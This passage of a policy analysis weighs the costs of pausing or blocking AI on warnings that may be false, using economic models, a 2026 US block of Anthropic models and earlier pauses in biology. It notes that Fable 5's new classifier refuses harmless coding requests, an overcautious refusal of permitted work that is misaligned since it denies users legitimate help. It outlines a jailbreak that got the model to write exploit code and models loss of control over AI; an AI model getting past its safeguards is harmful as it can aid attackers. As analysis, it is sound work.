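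Critics on the forum where the paper appeared made similar points. Some said that people also want humanity to continue, their children to have happy lives, or to live in a world they can understand. Others complained that the paper gives too little weight to other ways of saving lives, such as anti-ageing medicine or preserving the brains of the dead. A footnote in the paper allows the risk to mean the expected share of people who die. One critic pointed out that, under this definition, the simple model would justify killing 97 percent of humanity so that the other 3 percent could live for 1,400 years.

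Bostrom's paper explicitly considers only existing people. He told the forum critics that he would not endorse this perspective all things considered, but that he thinks it is worth studying as one part of a more complex view. He also argued that real governments are closer to it than to the opposite extreme, since they spend much more on their present citizens than on people who might live thousands of years from now. He conceded that readers may well quote the paper's conclusion without its conditions.

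He agreed that progress in anti-ageing medicine would make longer delays reasonable. In the paper's example, people become confident that age-related decline will slow by 90 percent within five years. They could then wait 50 years for a safer launch with a lower risk of death than 10 years of waiting carries today.

Even a small concern for future generations can justify a much longer wait. In the table's case of a 20 percent risk that falls by 10 percent a year, a purely self-interested person would wait eight months. Someone willing to give up a tenth of their expected remaining life for future people could wait nearly 11 years, by which time the risk would be about 6 percent. In an earlier paper, from 2003, Bostrom showed that if future people count fully, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they reduce the risk of extinction.

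Most of these objections concern the benefit of acting on a true warning and do little to reduce the estimated harm of acting on a false one. If the danger was imaginary, future generations were never at risk, and the people who died during the delay still lost whatever AI would have given them. The objection about preferences could reduce that estimate, because waiting harms people less if most of them care much less about living for 1,400 years than the model assumes.

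### The price of a 1 percent risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones starts from a value of a statistical life of $10 million. Avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is then worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the US economy produces per person in a year.

For 340 million Americans, removing a 1 percent risk is worth $34 trillion, and removing a smaller risk is worth proportionally less. This value is the most a government should be willing to lose on a warning that may prove false. It can also be used to work out how much a one-year delay would have to reduce risk to justify each of the losses calculated earlier.

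| Loss from a one-year delay | Reduction in everyone's risk of death that would justify it |
|---|---|
| $375 billion (AI adds half a point to growth, and output catches up within five years) | 0.011 percentage points |
| $3.75 trillion (the same, with no catch-up for 25 years) | 0.11 points |
| $6.1 trillion (the same, with health gains) | 0.18 points |
| $24 trillion (all American progress stops for a year and nobody makes it up) | 0.7 points |

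These numbers are small compared with the risks that many AI researchers discuss. Even in the third row, the required reduction is less than one in 500. On this valuation, a government can rationally spend trillions of dollars on a precaution that will probably prove unnecessary.

Like the break-even rule, the $100,000 figure holds only if the measure works. Suppose a warning has a 10 percent chance of being true, and a true warning means a 5 percent chance that everyone dies. A pause that halved that danger would lower each person's risk of death by 0.25 percentage points, which is worth $8.5 trillion. If the pause removed only a fiftieth of the same danger, it would be worth $340 billion, less than the cost of the cheapest delay in the table.

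Economists mostly infer the price people put on avoiding a risk of death from choices about small risks, so it may not apply to large ones. Scaling it up may overstate what people would give up, since few households could pay $100,000 to avoid a 1 percent risk.

Deaths caused by the delay should also be priced at $10 million each. If 50,000 Americans die because a cure arrives a year late, the loss is $500 billion, and a pause has to lower every American's risk of death by about 0.015 percentage points to make up for those deaths alone. Bostrom's model requires a much larger reduction because it assumes that each person who dies while waiting would otherwise have lived for centuries.

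### Gan's two kinds of hazard

Gan's economic model covers the period from when AI can fully automate software engineering to when it outperforms top human experts at nearly everything. In his scenario, this period lasts 18 months if development proceeds at full speed, with a 75 percent probability that people irreversibly lose control of AI.

The danger has two sources. State hazard comes from operating an existing model and accumulates with every month the model is in use. Step hazard comes from advancing to a stronger model whose properties are still unknown, and it depends on how far capability advances, not how quickly. Gan compares the two to the dangers a mountaineer faces from each day spent at high altitude and from each stretch climbed. A pause in development prevents further step hazard, but state hazard continues to accumulate while existing models remain in use.

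Safety research builds a stock of knowledge that reduces both hazards. If *h* is the state hazard per month, *k* the step hazard per unit of capability, and *S* the stock of safety knowledge, the monthly hazard is

(*h* + *k* × speed of development) × e^(−*S*)

In the scenario, one month of safety research at a company's usual level removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. The monthly hazards add up to a cumulative hazard *H*, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). A 75 percent probability corresponds to an *H* of 1.386.

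A pause is worthwhile if the knowledge it produces prevents more hazard than the waiting adds. At the start, new knowledge can help reduce the entire 1.386 of cumulative hazard that lies ahead, while the existing model adds only 0.002 a month. The first month of a pause therefore reduces cumulative hazard by 0.117, which lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 72 percent. Later months save less, and the value turns negative at month 15.9, when the existing model is already dangerous and little hazard remains ahead for new knowledge to reduce.

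Gan's result seems to contradict Bostrom's preference for late pauses, partly because the two mean different things by "early". Gan starts from an AI that has already automated software engineering, so his result gives no reason to pause years before that. They also differ about safety research. Gan's main scenario assumes that research is equally productive throughout and that all of its lessons still apply to stronger models. If productivity triples along the way and half of the earlier knowledge becomes useless, the best time to begin a twelve-month pause moves from the start to month 9.2. Even then, waiting until that month gains only about 3 percentage points over pausing immediately.

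### How a late starter can repeat the same path

In the scenario, a company at full speed uses half its compute to develop stronger models. Its compute quadruples during a one-year pause, so one eighth of the new total equals half of the original. The company can therefore repeat the full-speed path exactly one year late with one eighth of its compute, and use the rest for safety research and customers.

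It could also return to spending half its compute on development, which would make up some of the lost time, as in the rebound scenario, but leave less compute for safety. After a confirmed false alarm, officials would have good reason to allow this faster route. If they still weren't sure, repeating the old path would leave them more room for precautions.

Gan estimates what customers lose when a company first puts all its compute into safety research and then repeats the path. In the version with the smallest loss, safety research gets all the compute for 7.5 months, after which 21 percent goes to development, 40 percent to safety and 39 percent to customers. Over five years, customers lose 4.1 percent of the value they would have received at full speed. A stricter version is meant to keep the hazard within limits even if safety research is about 30 percent less productive than expected.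 In that version, customers receive nothing for 30 months and lose 13 percent.

The five-year percentages are low because services improve quickly and most of their value comes late in the period. Over the first two years, customers lose 52 percent of the value under the policy with the smallest losses and all of it under the strict one. If the full-speed path takes 36 months instead of 18, the five-year losses rise to 6.1 and 43 percent. An ordinary pause would hurt customers less at first, because companies would keep serving them with existing models.

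Gan does not discuss false alarms, but his loss figures can serve as an estimate of what customers would lose in one. He does not adjust the value of services for the chance that a catastrophe cuts them off, so the figures overstate the loss when the warning is true, because customers would probably not have received all those services even without a delay. If the warning is false, they would have received all of them, and they lose the full 4.1 to 13 percent with no reduction in risk. This estimate leaves out any damage to growth elsewhere in the economy and any effect on rivalry between states.

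### The same policy at lower risk

A 75 percent chance of catastrophe is far above most estimates. Gan cites a forecasting group that put the probability of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25 percent, and surveys in which the median AI researcher gave 5 to 10 percent for similar outcomes. In an appendix, he reruns the scenario at 25, 10 and 5 percent. He lowers the permitted monthly hazard in the same proportion, and the minimum productivity that safety research needs stays the same. The company therefore has to divide its compute the same way, and customers lose just as much.

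| Risk at full speed | Permitted hazard a month | Risk left under the cheapest policy | Five-year loss to customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 percent | 4.92 percent | 8 percent | 4.1 percent |
| 25 percent | 1.02 percent | 1.7 percent | 4.1 percent |
| 10 percent | 0.37 percent | 0.6 percent | 4.1 percent |
| 5 percent | 0.18 percent | 0.3 percent | 4.1 percent |

In every row after the first, the figures in the last two columns are those of the 75 percent case, scaled in proportion. The same sacrifice reduces risk by 67 percentage points in the first row and by fewer than 5 in the last. If there is no danger, customers still lose the 4.1 percent without any reduction in risk.

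A government could instead fix the permitted hazard at 4.92 percent a month, whatever the true danger turned out to be. Gan does not study that rule, but based on his numbers, it would probably cause much less delay on a false alarm. At a full-speed risk of 5 percent, the monthly hazard would peak at about 4.4 percent, so the limit would never slow anyone down. A pause of fixed length would cause delay even if the alarm were false. The limit loses this advantage if the assessors who measure the hazard share the mistaken belief that caused the alarm.

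Another drawback of hazard limits is that nobody can say in advance how long they will delay development. In the scenario, the limit delays it by a year if safety research is as productive as expected, by 25 months if half as productive, and by 52 months if a quarter as productive. With fixed shares of compute, or a pause with an end date, the length of the delay is known in advance but the reduction in risk is uncertain. A government mainly worried about overreacting has some reason to prefer a fixed date.

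Gan acknowledges that the inputs are judgments. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from the AI Futures Project. His estimate of what safety research achieves combines the project's judgment that a government cap on risk would lower the 75 percent to about 40 with his own assumption that the cap is equivalent to a twelve-month pause. If safety research achieved nothing, the project's option of setting minimum shares of compute for customers and safety would raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because companies would spend longer operating dangerous models. Figures such as 0.117 and month 15.9 describe one invented scenario and shouldn't be used to choose the date of a real pause.

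### When the risk estimate is too high

All of these models take the probability of catastrophe as an input. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to estimate this probability for disasters that have never happened. One team writes a detailed story of a catastrophe, and insurance underwriters then estimate how likely it is and how much damage it would do. An agency combines the estimates, publishes them and commissions another story.

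This is modelled on a US terrorism insurance programme that asks insurers to estimate their losses from imaginary attacks. One scenario specifies the Atlanta street corner where a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium, the amount of explosive and the wind direction. Carpenter and colleagues sketch an AI version in which a terrorist uses an AI model to design a nerve agent, makes it in a laboratory and spreads it through New York subway cars.

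The term "hyperanxiety" describes estimates that greatly exaggerate the probability or severity of a catastrophe. It matters most for "red line events", whose expected damage is high enough to make a regulator prohibit or delay AI. Expected damage is the frequency of an event multiplied by its average cost, so errors in the two multiply. Suppose a disaster has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year and would cost $1 trillion. The expected damage is $1 billion a year. If anxious experts overstate both numbers tenfold, the estimate becomes $100 billion, and a regulator whose red line is $50 billion will act even though the true expected damage is a fiftieth of that threshold.

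Carpenter and colleagues argue that detailed stories help restrain excessive pessimism. A vague warning that AI might kill millions gives an underwriter little to examine. In the subway story, the terrorist must obtain a capable model, get useful instructions from it, find a laboratory, make the poison and spread it without being caught. If each of those five steps had a 50 percent chance of success once the earlier ones had succeeded, the plot would succeed about 3 percent of the time. Detailed stories also show officials where a narrower measure, such as better laboratory security, might work as well as restricting AI.

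But the procedure can also create alarms. In the paper's model, an analyst who looks only at past events underestimates how often catastrophes happen, so adding imagined disasters raises the estimated total risk. That corrects complacency if the new estimates are sound, but nobody can check them against an actual loss. The paper's basic treatment of measurement error also assumes that estimates are as likely to be too low as too high, which doesn't hold under hyperanxiety. Averaging many estimates reduces random errors but does little if all the underwriters share the same fears. It therefore matters that the underwriters work independently of the people who write the stories, as Carpenter and colleagues recommend, and preferably of one another.

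## Two cases in which a government blocked an AI model

Two governments have cut off access to a leading AI model and later restored it. The United States blocked access in June 2026 because officials feared cyberattacks, and Italy did so in the spring of 2023 because of privacy law. Neither stopped anyone from developing new models, but users lost access, so the cases give some evidence about costs that doesn't depend on forecasts of what AI will do.

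### Five weeks in Washington

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which appeared in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). He gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary arrangement in which developers would let the government examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models qualified, using a classified test of their hacking abilities. Under one clause, nothing in that part of the order authorises a mandatory licence for releasing AI models.

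A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company not to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*. Export controls normally keep sensitive technology from going abroad, but this one also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models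 off for everyone, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. Its older models stayed in use.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. The jailbreak got Fable 5 to identify several software weaknesses and write code showing how to exploit one of them. The administration said Anthropic had not responded seriously when Amazon raised the problem, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026), citing Politico, reports that Amodei had also resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. Officials were separately worried about Mythos because they thought Anthropic had shared it with partners too closely linked to China. One was reportedly a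 South Korean telecommunications company, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026).

In the second case, Altman told OpenAI staff on 24 June that the government wanted the company to release its new model, GPT-5.6, to a short list of partners first, and would approve access customer by customer. The request came out of talks with the two White House offices responsible for cybersecurity and science policy. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) describes it as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. OpenAI complied, and about 20 companies got access on 26 June. According to *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (Axios, 2026), the company had been showing the model to officials for a month and knew it might have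 to stagger the release, but had not expected limits this strict.

Also on 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and government agencies. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day, after about 18 days offline. The White House cleared GPT-5.6 after technical tests, and OpenAI set its general release for 9 July (Holmberg, 2026, *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*). Most OpenAI customers therefore waited 13 days longer than the first 20.

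In exchange for the end of the controls, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, help write standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026). It also trained a new classifier (a smaller AI system that screens requests) that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases. For future models that advance abilities relevant to national security, it promised government testers expanded early access, help from its technical staff, and computing power for joint research.

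### Who lost what

Most of the evidence of financial losses consists of warnings and forecasts. *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (Business Standard, 2026) reports that Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, told investors in its prospectus that measures like the June controls could recur and cause "significant reputational harm". The company's separate warning of "material revenue losses" refers to events in February, when the president told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models and the Defense Department labelled the company a supply-chain risk.

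Anthropic's rapid growth slowed in the third quarter, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the prospectus. That quarter began on 1 July, the day Fable 5 returned, so sales missed during the block can't explain the slowdown. Customers who left in June and stayed away could have contributed to it, but Mowshowitz believes growth picked up again in the fourth quarter. Anthropic also had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year, which includes almost the whole block. A smaller developer with one product might have suffered much more.

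In June, the forecasting company FutureSearch estimated how the block would affect the value of Anthropic once Anthropic went public. Its median estimate rose from $1.05 trillion to $1.09 trillion, but only because SpaceX's successful share sale had made investors keener on very large AI companies. Its pessimistic estimate fell from $750 billion to $627 billion, which it attributed to the unresolved controls. FutureSearch's median forecast for Fable 5's return was around 22 July, though it thought the block could last into 2027. The model returned three weeks before the median date, so part of the added risk soon disappeared.

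Ordinary users lost a model they had been able to use for only three days. Few can have come to depend on it, and they still had Anthropic's earlier models. Cybersecurity teams that needed Mythos 5 probably lost more. Axios reported that the shutdown had stunted the cyber capabilities of allies around the world. Foreign organisations also had to wait longer than US ones. The approval of 26 June covered US institutions, and on 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating to bring back its international Glasswing partners.

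The GPT-5.6 restriction did not interrupt anyone's work, because customers had not yet started using the model, but they did miss some savings. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) describes Terra, the middle version, as roughly matching the company's previous model at half the price. A customer who would have switched on 26 June therefore paid about twice as much as necessary for another 13 days. OpenAI complained that this kind of process "keeps the best tools" from users, businesses and people defending computer systems.

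Evidence that foreign customers moved to other suppliers is thin. Semafor found that European officials and other allies were frustrated that they now depended on decisions made in Washington. In mid-June the cloud-computing analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) that foreign customers might gradually move away from American models, and that OpenAI might hesitate to release its next one. These were predictions, and he also expected the standoff to end within 48 hours. Frustrated officials may well buy less from American companies in the future, but governments take years to change their main suppliers, so the effect wouldn't show up in a few months of sales.

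### Was it a false alarm?

This warning was easy to test, unlike one about runaway AI research. The jailbreak adds little danger if other public models can do what the jailbroken model did. Anthropic tested other models and found that several weaker ones, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same weaknesses. Every model it tried, even its small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same code to exploit the one weakness.

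Anthropic has since proposed a scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Applied to Amazon's finding as Anthropic describes it, the four criteria give roughly this result:

| Criterion | A jailbreak is serious if | Amazon's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | it takes users far beyond existing tools | no gain, since weaker models did the same |
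| Breadth | it works for many kinds of attack | narrow, with one demonstrated exploit |
| Ease of use in an attack | little skill or effort is needed | unclear; the output was routine defensive work |
| Discoverability | other people can easily learn the technique | researchers had it within days of the release |

Only the last row gives much reason for concern, but even an easily found technique does little harm if it unlocks no new capabilities. On these facts, the jailbreak was a false alarm, because the danger was much smaller than officials believed.

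However, these facts come from Anthropic, whose product was at stake, and the government has not published the evidence it relied on. Anthropic reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's own testing centre, found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If so, the department's specialists did not share the alarm, at least not after two weeks of tests.

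Officials could still defend their decision by pointing to the underlying model's abilities. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software weaknesses than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 is the same model with safeguards added, and someone found a way past them almost immediately. Although that technique was harmless, the next one might not be. Anthropic concedes that researchers will probably eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities, for every current safeguard. On this view, the warning was about the safeguards in general, so tests of one technique can't refute it.

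That argument supports examining the safeguards closely, but it fits poorly with what the government did. If officials believed that the barrier around Fable 5 would eventually fail, a fix for one narrow technique gave them little reason to lift the controls. The separate worry about Mythos partners with links to China could have been justified even if the jailbreak was trivial, but it gave no reason to take Fable 5 away from the American public.

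### The cost of having no rules ready

Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on emerging technology, called the government's actions an overreaction to predictable safety concerns. He told Politico that officials had dismissed the risks, made no preparations and hired none of the experts they needed, and that the result was an "almost complete moratorium on new releases". He also thought the restrictions would soon hurt companies' profits. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) summarises the interview.

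At the end of June, "moratorium" fairly described the situation of the newest models from two of the leading developers, but not the whole industry's work. Both companies kept developing models and selling their older ones, and both had their new models on general sale within two weeks of Khan's comment. His stronger claim, that the approach did far more damage to AI than the Biden administration's controls on chips and model weights, is hard to assess without figures for the damage each caused.

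The administration defended itself by pointing to its speed. Commerce Department spokesman Benno Kass told Semafor that officials had worked for "just two weeks" to protect both security and American leadership in AI. According to Fortune (2026), officials had told Anthropic during the talks that they would end the restrictions once the company dealt with the security concerns, and they kept that promise.

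Khan's complaint about preparation matters for estimating *C*, the cost of acting on a false alarm, because some of the losses in June came from how the government acted rather than from its decision to act. The clearest example is the shutdown for American users. Officials wanted to keep foreigners from using the models, but their rule took effect at once, and Anthropic could obey it only by cutting everyone off. A few days' notice, or an order limited to cybersecurity tasks, might have served largely the same purpose while letting most people keep their access.

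The letter also contained no specific details of the danger. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued the same day, says the government had given the company only verbal evidence. By then Anthropic had reviewed what it believed was the underlying report and found that GPT-5.5 had the same abilities. A government team with the right staff could presumably have run the same comparison over a weekend. If it had, and had trusted the result, much of the 18 days would have been unnecessary.

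Six days into the block, four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked Lutnick for the standards behind the decision. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo, they asked whether other models had the same abilities, whether the department had tested all models against one standard, and what would have to happen before it restored access. They also asked whether the department had skipped the consultation between agencies and the public notice that the law requires before the government controls a newly identified technology. A policy prepared in advance would have answered most of these questions.

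Preparation can also cause delays. The review in the June order can last up to 30 days, which is longer than the block lasted. It is less disruptive, though, because it happens before customers start to rely on a model. It may also delay a release by less than the full 30 days, because the developer can finish its own tests during the review.

Early access alone would not have prevented these interventions, though. Anthropic had worked with the government for weeks before the launch to look for holes in Fable's safeguards, and officials had seen GPT-5.6 for a month before they restricted it. In both cases the government could examine the model but had no agreed standard for what counted as too dangerous. Anthropic argued that applying the standard implied by the June order to the rest of the industry would force every developer to stop releasing new models, since nobody can build safeguards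 without some narrow flaw.

Improvised rules may also reduce the information officials receive. Industry representatives told Politico that they hesitated to press the White House for answers because they feared it might impose export controls on them too, and one adviser compared the mood to "walking on eggshells". The next company to find a flaw in a partner's model now knows that the model might be pulled from the market for weeks if it reports the flaw. If companies report fewer flaws, the government will have less warning of real dangers.

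### What remained after July

The block ended on 1 July, but the government kept some of the influence it had gained. When Lutnick partly relaxed the controls on 26 June, he reserved the right to change the licence requirements and the list of approved organisations. According to Bove, one obstacle to Anthropic's share sale was the risk that officials could switch off its models again.

By mid-July the administration was deciding which organisations could use the most capable cybersecurity models, according to two people who spoke to CNBC. Anthropic had previously chosen the members of Project Glasswing itself, as OpenAI had for a similar programme, Daybreak, but both now needed government approval for their lists. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed, as Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*.

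The administration finalised its testing framework in August but did not publish it. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* which models the framework covered, who could see it, and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If Conner is right that the framework is licensing in practice, the government has ended up close to what it declined to authorise in the June order.

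Money and staff were also uncertain. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order relies on existing budgets, and that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the new clearinghouse meant to collect reports of software weaknesses. It was unclear which agency had the resources to develop the tests. The paper also warns that a voluntary system leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part. Refusal is less likely after the events of June, because developers have now seen the government block a model.

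Whether these lasting effects count as harm from the false alarm depends on what happens next. Officials now have working contacts at the companies, some practice, and an established way to limit access, which would all help if a future warning were true. But a customer abroad can't plan around an unpublished rule, and a developer outside the arrangement can't tell how long its next release might take. Fable 5 has also blocked harmless coding requests more often since it returned with its new classifier. Anthropic has promised to refine the classifier, but until it does, programmers will face this minor inconvenience because of a jailbreak that apparently gave attackers nothing new.

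### Italy's month without ChatGPT

Economists have measured the effects of the Italian block in more detail. On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, announced an immediate temporary ban on OpenAI's processing of Italian users' personal data. It argued that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting masses of personal data to train its models and did not check users' ages. OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT in Italy.

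In the second week of April the Garante published a list of conditions, including clearer privacy information, a way for people to object to the use of their data, and age checks. OpenAI met enough of them to restore access on 28 April, four weeks after the ban. The Garante was enforcing privacy law and had not predicted a catastrophe, so the case is weak evidence about whether officials can recognise a false alarm. But it provides an estimate of what people lose when a popular AI tool suddenly becomes unavailable.

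In a 2023 paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used hourly data on the output of more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, in Italy and other European countries. They compared the change in Italian output after the ban with the change elsewhere, assuming that both would otherwise have followed the same trend. Italian output fell by about 50 percent in the first two business days and then recovered.

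The loss adds up to roughly one day's work per programmer over a ban of about 18 working days. An analyst who saw only the first two days and assumed the drop would continue would have estimated a loss of nine days.

Programmers recovered partly by evading the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky tracked daily Google searches and use of Tor, a network that hides its users' locations. They compared Italy with a weighted mix of other countries that had behaved similarly before the ban, and found that use of tools for getting around censorship rose significantly in Italy. They concluded that people adapted quickly but lost working time doing so. Italians could also use Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on an OpenAI model and stayed available.

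A drop of half still seems too large to come from the loss of ChatGPT itself, which was four months old and which many programmers had barely tried. Time spent looking for a way around the ban could explain some of the drop, and so could random variation over two days. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, a later version of the paper from 2024, used daily data on a larger sample of more than 36,000 GitHub users and measured the quality of the code as well as its quantity. It found that less experienced Italian programmers briefly produced more and better code during the ban, while experienced ones became less productive on routine tasks. The evidence therefore no longer supports the conclusion that the ban made everyone less productive. Beginners may have done better because they had been losing time to ChatGPT's mistakes in early 2023, when its models were far weaker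 than today's.

Investors seem to have reacted more strongly. In *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, another early study of the ban, Jeremy Bertomeu and three colleagues compared the share prices of Italian companies that were more and less exposed to generative AI. The more exposed companies had returns about 9 percent lower during the ban.

Four weeks without a chatbot can't have destroyed that much value. A company worth 15 times its yearly profit would lose only about 0.5 percent of its value if it earned nothing for four weeks, and no Italian company depended on ChatGPT that heavily. Either investors feared a much longer or wider ban, or the exposed companies did badly for some other reason, such as a poor month for technology shares. If investors did fear a longer or wider ban, then even a short restriction can cost shareholders a lot, because nobody knows at the start that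 it will be short. The Garante's published conditions should have reduced that fear. In the American case, investors had only Lutnick's assurance that the controls would end once he was satisfied.

### What a long halt would change

Both blocks took away something people were already using, and the best-documented harm was the interruption. A pause in development would not cause that harm, because existing models would keep running. The closest precedent in that respect is the GPT-5.6 restriction, which made customers wait for a model they had never had. They went without its better performance and lower prices for 13 days, a real loss but one that is hard to see in statistics.

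In the first Italian study, output fell sharply at once and recovered within days as people found substitutes, whereas the loss from a long pause would probably start small and grow. Multiplying the daily loss from a short block by the length of a pause could therefore give a total that is much too high or much too low.

Evading a development pause would also be different from evading Italy's block on ChatGPT. An Italian programmer could use a VPN to reach ChatGPT because it was still available in other countries, but a VPN can't provide access to a model that no company has trained. Developers would be the ones with a reason to evade a pause, and they might move their work abroad, which takes far more money and planning than installing a VPN.

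Both governments reversed themselves within a month. In each case, the company knew what it had to fix, could fix it in weeks, and was losing customers until it did. A mistaken long halt may be harder to end, because the fear behind it is that AI research will run out of control, and no filter or privacy notice would settle that. Officials would have to decide how much evidence of safety is enough, with fewer new models to test.

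## What earlier precautionary stops in other technologies cost

Scientists and governments have stopped work on other technologies after warnings that later looked exaggerated, and some of those stops lasted for years. Some fields made up the lost time within months, while others never returned to their earlier course of development.

### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1975

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. Some feared that a gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory and spread cancer. In July 1974, Paul Berg of Stanford and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off experiments that gave bacteria new toxin genes or new antibiotic resistance, and experiments that put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. No government ordered the stop, but researchers generally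 complied.

The pause on some recombinant DNA experiments lasted about seven months. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed that most of the paused work could resume, with precautions matched to the estimated danger. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, issued rules for its grant holders in June 1976.

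Nobody has estimated the cost of the seven-month pause on some recombinant DNA experiments, and any lasting loss is hard to find. Genentech, founded in April 1976 to commercialize the technique, announced in 1978 that it had made human insulin in bacteria, and US regulators approved the drug in 1982.

The rules that followed the moratorium probably hindered research more than the moratorium itself did. In 1978 a Harvard team flew to a British military laboratory to try to copy the human insulin gene, because the rules required the strictest containment for this work. Genentech avoided that requirement by building its gene chemically instead of taking it from human cells.

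NIH began to relax its recombinant DNA rules in 1978, and tests of the danger helped it relax them further. Government scientists put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria, gave the bacteria to mice, and found that the bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. They could do this because the rules allowed even feared experiments in a sufficiently secure laboratory. By the early 1980s most recombinant DNA work needed no special approval.

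### Gain-of-function research, 2014 to 2017

The gain-of-function research discussed here makes a virus more contagious or deadly to learn how it might evolve. In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for such experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. Earlier that year government laboratories had mishandled anthrax, found forgotten vials of smallpox and contaminated a mild bird flu with a deadly one. Epstein (2025) points out in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* that none of these accidents involved a virus engineered to be more dangerous. But they showed that even the laboratories with the best safety procedures made serious mistakes.

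The US health department's *U.S. Government Gain-of-Function Deliberative Process and Research Funding Pause* (2014) gave 12 months as the intended length of the review, but the funding pause lasted 38 months. The government's scientific advisers delivered their recommendations after 19 months, and officials took another 19 to turn them into a policy. In January 2012, bird flu researchers had agreed to a voluntary 60-day pause, which lasted a year.

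The pause was narrow on paper. NIH first identified 18 projects that might fall under it, and Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research* gives the final number as 21. The head of a funding agency could exempt research "urgently necessary" for public health or national security, and NIH eventually made exceptions for ten projects.

The caution also disrupted research that the government had not meant to stop. Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024) describes a virologist whose grant for work on a low-risk flu strain stalled for months, and another who had to stop all his laboratory's work on seasonal flu. Seema Lakdawala, then at the University of Pittsburgh, received a shipment of deliberately weakened bird flu viruses in 2017. University safety officers brought police to confiscate them, and she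 hired a lawyer before the university accepted that the viruses were harmless. She now avoids experiments that might cause similar trouble. These are a few scientists' own accounts, so they can't show how much research the field lost.

Others returned to their work. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who had led one of the most controversial bird flu studies, planned to propose experiments that the pause had prevented, according to CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*. Troy Sutton told his wife in 2014 that it might be time to leave academic research, but the NZ Herald reports that he opened his own laboratory at Penn State in 2017.

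The new review system also caused delays. One team applied in February 2022 to study mutations in a weakened Covid virus. Reviewers rejected the proposal in July 2024, partly because the results might no longer be useful after so long. According to Epstein, the health department reviewed only four proposals in seven years. It approved two with changes, funded only the safer parts of a third and rejected the fourth. Yet when other researchers surveyed biosafety staff, 63 of 361 respondents said their institutions did this kind of work. Either many of them misunderstood the definition, or the system was missing most of the research it was meant to review.

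The field faced new restrictions in July 2025, when NIH suspended funding for 40 experiments. Reason (2025) reports that even critics of gain-of-function research objected, because the list included bacteria and fungi that posed little danger to the public. About half the projects concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to treatment. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that they remain suspended under a July 2026 policy that bans federal funding for seven kinds of experiment. *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026) reports that the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who had long wanted stricter controls, said the new policy could turn out either too permissive or too restrictive. Suspicion that Covid came from a laboratory contributed much more to these later restrictions than the 2014 pause did.

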